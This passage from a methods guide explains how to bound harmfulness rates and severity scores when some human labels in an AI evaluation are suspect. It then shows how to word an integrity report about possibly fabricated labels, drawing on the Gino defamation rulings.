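These bounds account only for the uncertainty from missing labels in this set of 200 responses. A different set of 200 would give a somewhat different rate. Extending each end by the usual 95% margin of error widens the range from 15–35% to about 10–42%.

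For severity scores, the investigator can replace every suspect score with the lowest possible value, then with the highest. If the 160 usable scores average 2.1 on a 1-to-5 scale, the mean for all 200 lies between 1.88 and 2.68. The same method works for a median. Suppose seven experts rate a model's help with biological weapons from 0 to 4 and give scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, for a median of 2. If both 3s are suspect and the true scores could have been 0, the median could be as low as 1, which matters if a median of 2 is the developer's warning level.

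The investigator should decide which grades to exclude before seeing how removing them affects the result, and should exclude a whole batch, or all of a rater's grades, when the problem affects all of them. Otherwise the investigator could pick out the grades they dislike and introduce a new bias while correcting the old one.

### Wording the report

When the evidence is mainly statistical, the report might say:

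> A and B gave the same label to 190 of the 200 responses, including 14 that an expert later labelled differently. Independent raters would probably have matched on about 166, allowing for difficult responses. Shared training or a flaw in the rubric could explain the difference. The researchers say that A and B worked separately, but they no longer have the edit history. Readers should not treat the agreement figure as evidence of independent grading.

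This wording includes the researchers' answer and identifies the claim readers can no longer rely on. It doesn't mention fabrication, which the statistics can't establish.

With stronger evidence, the report can be more direct:

> The 200 labels recorded as B's are fabricated. The person named as B told the university's integrity office that they had graded no responses, and the staffing firm has no record of giving them the work. The file history shows that the lead researcher's account entered all 200 labels in 14 minutes. The researcher said that B had emailed the labels, but B denies this and the university's mail server has no such message. The corrected harmfulness rate excludes these labels. The integrity office is investigating who entered them and why.

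The second version calls the labels fabricated but doesn't say that the researcher fabricated them, because someone else could have used the account. Saying so would be reasonable if the researcher admitted it or the integrity office found them responsible.

Both versions give the facts behind their conclusions, which also matters legally. ACLU's *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023) describes the American rule that statements of opinion are protected as long as speakers share the facts that led to them. Harvard's retraction notices to journals are a useful model. Bloomberg Law's *Harvard Professor's Defamation Claim Tossed by Federal Judge* (2024) quotes the ruling, which noted that the notices "do not directly accuse Professor Gino of data fraud" and explain their basis at length.

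Careful wording doesn't prevent a lawsuit, and winning one can be expensive. In July 2025, Judge Joun refused to make Gino pay the bloggers' legal costs, according to Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins a Round in Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025). Defamation law also differs between countries, so an investigator should get legal advice before naming anyone.
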